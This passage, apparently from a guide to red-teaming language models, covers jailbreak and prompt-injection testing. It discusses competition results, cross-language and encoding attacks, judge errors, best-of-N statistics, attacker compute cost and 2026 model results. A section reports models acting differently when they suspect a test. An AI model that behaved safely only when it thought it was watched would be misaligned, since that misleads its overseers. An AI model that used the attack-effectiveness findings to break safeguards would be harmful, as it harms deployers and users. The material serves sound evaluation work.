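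The model that writes the attacks shouldn't also be a target, or the test will be harder for it than for the others. Maple and colleagues discovered after their run that one of their eight targets had helped generate one of the attacks. They kept the attack because they calculated that removing it wouldn't change the model's grade.

### What human attackers add

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal this to the user.

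The organisers hid the models' names so that people wouldn't all attack the famous ones. Every model failed at least once, and 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful when models already resist the known fixed attacks, because they show what dedicated people can still find. However, participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers wasn't clearly related to the success rate. The differences between models are therefore probably real, although the exact percentages would change with a different group of participants.

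After the competition, 2,679 successful attacks were rerun on all the models. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded against each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on one of the weakest, Qwen3 VL 235B, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Testers building a fixed set from old attacks should therefore collect them from the most resistant models available.

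The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released to the public are a poor test of strong models. To avoid arming attackers, they sensibly published only attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, 95 in total.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists several new rounds of the competition in 2026, most recently in August. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round to keep the test from becoming outdated, so a model's success rate may change between rounds even if the model stays the same.

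Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a smaller exercise in January 2026 to look for data leaks in several languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries sent more than 80 people with backgrounds in AI, security, linguistics and sociology. They had three hours to attack seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a language of their region, such as Khmer, Thai or Japanese. Each application held a secret string, and an attack succeeded if the participant extracted it, which made success easy to check, as in TensorTrust.

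| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting uneven understanding of different languages | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and cultural cues | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that safeguards built for English can't be relied on in other languages. The evidence for this is clearest for unusual spelling and encoding. For disguised tasks, the difference between languages is only one percentage point, and cultural cues worked better in English. Participants attacked the same applications in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other. The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each, and larger commercial models might do better.

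Even so, an English prompt set would have missed the difference in encoding attacks. Translating the set might not be enough either, because the Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay extracted secrets more easily than formal Malay translated from English. A provider planning to sell the mail assistant in Malaysia would need testers who know how people there write.

### How many attempts?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt doesn't show that an attack can't work. CAISI repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have worked at least once in 25 tries. The average reached only 80%, so repetition must have helped some attacks much more than others.

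The threat model should determine the number. The stranger who sends mail can try several times at almost no cost, while someone whose account the provider closes after the first suspicious request may get only one chance. Ten attempts would be a reasonable starting point for the mail assistant. The number of conversations grows quickly:

100 goals × 5 attack families × 10 attempts = 5,000 conversations

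That total is for one model in one configuration. Testing it with and without filters doubles the total to 10,000 conversations, and if each has four turns, the model has to produce 40,000 replies. The run still covers only 100 goals. More attempts at each goal give a better picture of a persistent attacker, but the tester needs more goals to find out whether the model is weak in other areas.

Screening the attacks first saves money in large tests. Trying all 1,500 combinations on 360 goals with four models would have taken Timm and colleagues 2.16 million conversations. Instead, they started with 40 goals, eight in each of five risk areas, which comes to 240,000 conversations. A combination that worked on at least half of the eight goals in an area went on to a second round with 24 new goals. Those that passed again were tried on all 72 goals in the area.

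This is an efficient way to find out whether a widely effective jailbreak exists. It is less suitable for estimating an average success rate, because an attack that works on a quarter of the goals will usually drop out in the first round, even though it might be useful to a real attacker.

### Controls and the Resilience Gap

The suite also needs harmless requests to measure over-refusal. For the mail assistant, these could be requests to summarise ordinary mails, some of which contain innocent instructions, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. The tester should run them under the same settings and filters as the attacks. Few customers would accept a filter that blocks a third of their ordinary mail, even if it also blocks most attacks.

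Another useful control is to send the harmful request without any attack. If the model already answers it, the attack can't take the credit. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has built its jailbreak benchmark around this comparison and calls the result the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Suppose model A replies safely to 95% of plain harmful requests and 80% of disguised ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Model B replies safely to 70% and 65%, a gap of 5 points. Model A is safer in both conditions, even though its gap is larger. The gap measures how much the attacks lower the rate of safe replies, so readers also need the two original percentages to see how safe the model is.

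The first version, 0.5, came out in October 2025. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the safety scores of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.81 points under attack. The results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, reports that 35 of the 39 received a lower grade, but it doesn't name the models. Version 0.7 (MLCommons, 2026), released in February 2026, is a method for classifying attacks by how they work and includes no new results.

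The latest version, 1.0, is from October 2026. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models, both plainly and in disguised forms. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since version 0.5, so this result doesn't show that models have improved.

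The gap was largest for violent crimes, where the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks had the most room to raise the rate where models normally refuse most reliably. But 24 requests to each of eight models gave 192 plain replies in this category, so the starting figure of 1.56% represents only three unsafe replies.

The gap also varied with model size. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which puts the average for the five larger ones at roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The automated judge may also have misread some replies, and Maple and colleagues warn that its errors make the percentages imprecise.

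A tester can help determine why a model refuses disguised harmful requests by putting harmless requests into the same disguises. If the model answers these properly, it can interpret the format and probably refuses the harmful versions because of their content. If it refuses the harmless ones too, it has learned to reject the disguise. Maple and colleagues may test these two kinds of refusal separately in future work. Rejecting anything that looks like a jailbreak might have little effect on ordinary users, but it would leave the model vulnerable to new disguises.

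### Keeping a record

The tester should save every prompt and reply in full, with the time, the model's identifier, the settings and any tool calls. Where possible, the tester should label refusals, filter blocks and technical errors separately. Otherwise, requests that failed during an API outage could be counted as attacks the model resisted.

The record should include failed attempts too. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes make up 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts, a rate that can be calculated only because the organisers also saved the attempts that were not submitted.

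Saved replies also let testers look for mistakes in their own set-up. Timm and colleagues limited the length of some models' answers, and their saved replies showed that fewer than 0.1% of those answers might have been cut off. The record will contain working attacks and harmful answers, so testers need to restrict access to it. Maple and colleagues reserve theirs for authorised auditors and researchers.

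### When the model has seen the test

Public prompts can end up in a model's training data because the provider collects text from the internet or deliberately trains on the benchmark. The model may then resist those prompts without resisting similar ones. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so they mostly wrote their own versions of the underlying ideas.

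Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret for the same reason. But the 264 plain requests come from a public practice set, so a model may have been trained on them. The team plans to switch to a private set. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, and it may not last if the tester sends the prompts to a company that stores them.

A tester who has to use a public attack set can write a few dozen new attacks of the same kinds and compare the results. If the model resists 95% of the public attacks but only 70% of the new ones, the public score probably overstates its resistance. The new attacks could also be stronger, so it helps to run both sets on an older model released before the public set came out.

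### When the model notices the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the prompts. Nayan and colleagues tried to measure this by adding a sentence to HarmBench prompts. On average, the 35 models complied with 18.0% of the harmful requests without the sentence and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the reply. For one model, a change of framing cut compliance by 44.3 percentage points.

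However, telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance even more, to 12.2%. If models complied less simply because they were being tested, this should have increased compliance. Perhaps both sentences made them more cautious. Sending the same harmless prompts twice produced almost no difference, so random variation in the set-up doesn't explain the drop.

*SayDo* (2026) tested the safety of models that control simulated robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of longer ones in which they controlled the robot step by step. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared suspicious and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it act more safely, in which case artificial tests would make models look safer than they are. But the scenarios that looked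 most like tests may also have been easier to refuse for other reasons.

The remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. Dziemian and colleagues used real code repositories and conversations based on transcripts from coding tools. For the mail assistant, a mailbox with a few hundred dull messages would be more convincing than one that contains only the attack. Testers can also search the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion and compare attack success rates between runs with and without those signs. This works less well on commercial models that show only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, because the absence of visible suspicion is then weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

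## From model replies to a score

After a run, the tester has thousands of saved replies. To turn them into a score, someone has to decide which replies count as successful attacks, how to combine several attempts at the same goal, and how much uncertainty to report.

### Who judges the replies?

Some attacks leave evidence that a short program can check. If the mail assistant forwarded a private message to the attacker, the program will find it in the sent mail, much as TensorTrust's program looked for a password. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because a model may refuse in its first sentence and help in its second, or agree and then write nothing useful.

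*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers judge whether an attack succeeded. Of these, 39 used classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and 35 used language models with written judging instructions. Fourteen searched the replies for refusal phrases, and only 13 used human judges. Some papers combined methods. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

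Wan and colleagues then ran eight of these automated judges on the same replies. To get the replies, they took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused 2023 dataset, and attacked two old open-weight models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand.

The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both of these figures are for the same 520 replies from Llama 3.

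| Judge | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A tester using the HarmBench classifier would have concluded that Llama 2 was the weaker model, while one using OpenAI's moderation tool would have concluded the opposite. The hand labels show little difference between the two models, and the two models' scores from each of the other six judges were within one percentage point of each other.

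The two judges made different kinds of errors. On Llama 3, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks labelled successful by hand, and 14 of those involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool raised 34 false alarms, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool reads the reply without the request, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for harmful text.

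Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it as violent and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could hurt anyone. When labeling replies by hand, they counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successful attacks even if the instructions wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. A provider testing whether its refusal training holds up could reasonably count the pirate story as a successful attack, but one estimating real-world damage shouldn't.

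Even a single judge can produce several success rates. One of the eight marked each reply from 1 to 5. Counting marks of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

Large differences show up whichever judge is used. A second attack, which disables refusals by altering the model's internal calculations, scored far higher than GCG with all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge matters most when two models or two attacks have similar scores.

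### What judge errors do to the number

Suppose an attack really succeeds in a share *a* of cases. The judge correctly flags some share of these successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). The successes contribute TPR × a to the measured success rate, and the failures, which make up 1 − a of the cases, contribute FPR × (1 − a):

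expected success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how a judge can invent a difference between two models. The attack succeeds half the time on both models (a = 0.5), and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistake. On model A it misses more successes, and on model B it raises more false alarms. The results they give follow if its TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on model A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on model B:

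- Model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The two models are equally weak, but Model B looks clearly weaker. Knowing that the judge is 80% accurate doesn't help, because its accuracy is the same for both.

The moderation tool's 7.7% for Llama 3 is a real example of the same problem. The tool caught only 6 of the 26 labelled successes, a TPR of 0.23, and wrongly flagged 34 of the 494 failures, an FPR of 0.069. The formula then gives 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.069 × 0.95 = 0.077. This is fairly close to the true rate of 5.0%, but 34 of the 40 flagged replies were false alarms.

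False alarms matter more as models become more resistant, because nearly all the replies are then failed attacks, which the judge can mistake for successful ones. If a judge wrongly flags one failed attack in twenty, a model that resists every attack will still get an attack success rate of about 5%.

Judges do seem to treat models differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

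The least favourable evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's lowest accuracy was 45%, for one combination of model and attack. Checking whether several judges agreed didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimous but wrong.

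However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so its sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical run. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 replies were failed attacks. A judge would therefore look much more accurate over a whole run than it did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the success rate depends on the difficult replies. The judges disagreed on 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 labelled as successful attacks.

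### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true success rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind, in which the tester estimates both error rates from a sample that people and the judge have both labelled. The correction gives exactly the true value for both imaginary models. For model A, (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B, (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5.

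Measuring the error rates on one model and using them for all the others saves money on labelling, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. With model A's error rates, the corrected figure for model B would be (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.73, which would widen a false gap of 0.14 between the two models to 0.23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real judges marking exam answers. In biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Using shared error rates for the two models in that subject ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The same could happen in attack tests, where models' refusals also differ in style.

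The correction is also unreliable when TPR − FPR is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If the difference is 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.10 in the corrected one. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model before relying on any corrected result, and treating all the estimates with more caution when the difference is low.

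When successes are rare, a simpler way to deal with false alarms is to have people read every reply the judge flags. For the moderation tool and Llama 3, that would have meant reading 40 replies instead of 520. This wouldn't recover the 20 successes the tool missed, so the tester should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

### When the "harmful" request is harmless

Even a perfect judge can't make up for a test that uses the wrong requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, each supposed to break a rule in AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and in categories such as adult content the rate reached 80% to 94%.

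One of the adult content requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. There is nothing wrong with answering either. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, and answering yes is not the same as doing it.

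A high success rate with no attack is a reason to read the requests before blaming the model, because the requests may be mild. Success rates may also differ between categories because one contains milder requests than another.

### Combining repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

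success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that rarely works on a single try can still be likely to work at least once over many tries. If it has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Their method drew 392 replies per goal, while GCG got one. It left the wording of the request unchanged and tried 49 combinations of sampling settings, which control how the model picks each next word, with eight replies for each combination. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if that reply passed the judge.

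Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these two rates measure different things and can't show which method is better. GCG refined each attack over 500 steps, but only the final version counted. They suggest that a fairer test would have counted an attack as successful if any of 392 versions from along the way had worked.

They also repeated the experiment to test whether the sampling settings alone affected the success rate. With a single try, the rate stayed at around 20% for almost all the settings. With the best of 49 tries, it rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to some that previously had none. Raising a request's chance from zero to 2% barely changes the single-try average, but it gives the request about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

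Repeating a plain request can succeed almost as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each and with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' own study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, and the harmless requests in the set will have raised both. Still, anyone who reports success within 50 attempts should also report the success rate for 50 plain repetitions.

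False alarms add up in the same way. If no attack ever works but the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, about 39% of goals will have at least one "success" after 50 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The suggested remedy is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because they are less likely to all be mistakes.

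### Real attempts are not independent

Published results offer a check on the formula. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical report that accompanies a model's release) includes a test of indirect prompt injection in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts that at least one of fifteen independent attempts should succeed 1 − 0.969^15 = 38% of the time, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

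The most likely explanation is that the model's weakness is concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose that each attack attempt has a 15.5% chance of success in 20 out of 100 scenarios, and no chance in the other 80. The average success rate for one attempt is still 3.1%. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will probably have succeeded in most of the 20 weak scenarios but in none of the other 80. The overall success rate is then about 18%, close to what Anthropic reported. Many other patterns would fit the two figures equally well, but in all of them the model is much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

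The gap between predicted and measured success rates grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

Anthropic also published results in which all the successful attacks came from one scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

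So a tester can't work out success within k attempts from the single-attempt rate, and has to measure it or model the differences between goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take the second route. They give each goal its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this leads to:

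success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

The tester estimates C and α from a smaller run. A low α means that many goals have a close to zero chance of success, so the success rate climbs slowly. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. If real attackers can make many attempts, testing each goal only once would have shown the wrong attack as the greater threat.

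One weakness of the method is that the predicted rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If some goals are out of reach, as they might be when a permission limit blocks the action, the prediction will be too high for very large numbers of attempts.

### How uncertain is the result?

In an earlier example, 30 of 200 attacks succeeded, a rate of 0.15. Another 200 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 30 successes in 200, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.21. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many attacks.

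That calculation uses the Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues also use. The simpler textbook method adds and subtracts the same margin from the observed rate, and it is unreliable for low rates. With one success in 100, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%, but a success rate can't be negative.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. For the Llama 3 replies, the Wilson intervals are about 1.0% to 3.5% with the HarmBench classifier and 5.7% to 10.3% with OpenAI's moderation tool. These intervals don't overlap, although both judges scored the same 520 replies. A larger test would have made both intervals narrower and the disagreement clearer. If the tester corrects for the judge's errors, the interval also has to include the uncertainty in the estimated error rates, as both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and Fiedler point out.

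Sometimes no attack succeeds. The measured rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures in a row, set the chance of such a run at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

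The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true attack success rate for scenarios like these could be as high as 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3%. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 scenarios without a successful attack.

The 300 scenarios have to be different, because running one scenario 300 times shows only that this scenario is hard to break. If all 2,800 attempts on the 14 computer-use scenarios had failed, applying the rule to the attempts would have given an upper limit of 0.1%. Applying it to the scenarios would have given 21% (or 19% with the exact formula, since the shortcut is less accurate for small numbers). A deployer needs the second figure, because users will give the agent other tasks and the first figure covers only more attempts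 at the same 14.

The actual result, one broken scenario in 14, has an interval from about 1% to 31%. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent would have given a much lower and narrower interval, from 0.3% to 0.9%.

When there are several attempts per goal, the tester can get a valid interval by resampling whole goals, a procedure known as the bootstrap. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) do this for their jailbreak tests in *Risk Under Pressure*. A computer draws goals at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, and calculates the success rate for that draw. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. For the computer-use test, about 35% of draws would leave out the one broken scenario and give a rate of zero, so the interval would start at zero.

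Comparing many models or judges also makes it more likely that a chance difference will look like a real one. With eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Wan and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold for their eight judges. The gap between the two Llama models was then no longer significant when measured with the HarmBench classifier, but it was still significant with the moderation tool. The moderation tool's gap came mostly from false alarms, so the stricter threshold did not protect against a bad judge.

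### Measuring the attacker's cost instead

Success within k attempts counts every attempt equally, whatever it costs. Suppose one attack costs a cent per try and works once in a hundred tries, and another costs five dollars and works half the time. The second has a success rate fifty times higher, but it takes two tries per success on average, which costs ten dollars. The first takes about 100 tries per success, which costs only one dollar, so a sensible attacker would start with it.

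Ehghaghi and colleagues measure how much computation an attack takes, counted in operations. Running a language model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 7 billion parameters that handles 300 tokens needs about 4.2 trillion operations. For each attempt, the researchers add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the attack. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far, and find the number at which the share reaches 50%.

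The test covered three attacks, with up to ten attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests. The attack that needs the least compute inserts the request into ready-made templates. GCG needs much more because it tries 128 changes to the attack string at every step. The third attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure. This table gives compute in trillions of operations.

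| Model | GCG: cost to reach 50% | Templates: cost to reach 50% | Templates: success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 24.5 | 83% |

Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold, while the compute needed for the templates rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. The second claim is convincing, since the templates still worked on 94% of requests. The first needs qualifying because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each attempt takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no better at resisting. This alone could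 explain most of the 20-fold increase. GCG's success rate within ten attempts did fall from 99% to 73%, so resistance also improved somewhat.

The last two rows compare a model with a version that had extra safety training. The training slightly raised the cost of breaking the model with templates. It seems to have made the model easier to break with GCG, which reached 50% within ten attempts only after the training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of characters. The cost of breaking the safety-trained model with templates also varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. An average over all the requests would have hidden this variation.

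Attacks that never reach a 50% success rate are hard to compare by the computing needed to reach it, so the researchers also calculate how much the success rate rises per unit of computing. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, but PAIR raised the success rate about seven times as much per operation, which made it the more practical threat.

Computing operations are a reasonable unit for someone who runs an open-weight model on his own machines. They are less informative about attacks on a commercial model, where the attacker pays by the token, may lose his account and may spend days thinking up a new approach. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out practical constraints, and they didn't test any closed models or attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. Their results also depend on an automated judge. If it wrongly counts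 a failed attack as a success, the model appears to take less computing to break than it does.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the attacker's effort by the amount of conversation instead. The tester allows the attacker a fixed number of strategies and a fixed number of turns for each, and records how soon the first jailbreak occurs. This is easier to apply to a commercial model, because the tester only has to count messages. The best unit depends on the threat model. For the stranger who writes to the mail assistant, computing power costs almost nothing, so the number of suspicious emails he can send before the user notices is a better measure of his effort.

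## What tests of current models have found

Security companies, government institutes, non-profits and model providers published attack results for current models in 2026. Almost no model resisted every attack. Attack success rates depend heavily on the test, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05% to 33.3%. Many testers also have a stake in the results because they sell the models or protection for them.

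### Jailbreaks of commercial models

In May 2026, Cisco published a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could reword a refused request, play a role or escalate step by step. The attack success rate ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% on single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

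| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast (with reasoning off) did equally badly against single-prompt attacks. Against attacks spread over a conversation, Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models tested and Grok was the least. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have missed this difference.

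For eight models, the rates for single prompts and conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five did worse in conversations and three, all from Amazon, did better. Cisco concludes that resistance to one prompt and resistance to a persistent attacker are separate properties. That is probably right, but the two tests seem to differ in more than the number of turns. Single-prompt attacks succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the conversation tests included murder and prompt extraction. Amazon's models may have done better in conversations partly because they refuse requests about murder more often than requests for profanity.

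The exact order of the models is also less certain than it looks in the table. Six models scored between 11.2% and 13.5% in conversations, and the margin of error would be about 3 points either way if the 466 attacks on each model were independent. The real margin is wider because those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model.

Cisco has a security business that benefits from alarming results. Its researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and they attacked the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed assistant would fail. They are more useful for comparing models, since every model was given the same test. Settings can also make a large difference. Switching on reasoning halved the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations.

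Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested only the most dangerous requests, using 360 goals about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. They counted universal jailbreaks, meaning those that reached the 75% cut-off in at least one area. The results are from summer 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
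|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, as were more than three quarters of the expert's combinations. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 on that model for hacking alone.

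Unlike the $58, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. FAR.AI calculated it after finding no universal jailbreak, so it depends largely on how many combinations the team tried and what the queries cost. If the team had tried 10,000 combinations without success instead of 1,000, the limit would have been much higher for the same models. The limit also doesn't rule out a cheaper attack adapted to the model, because FAR.AI ran only fixed attacks.

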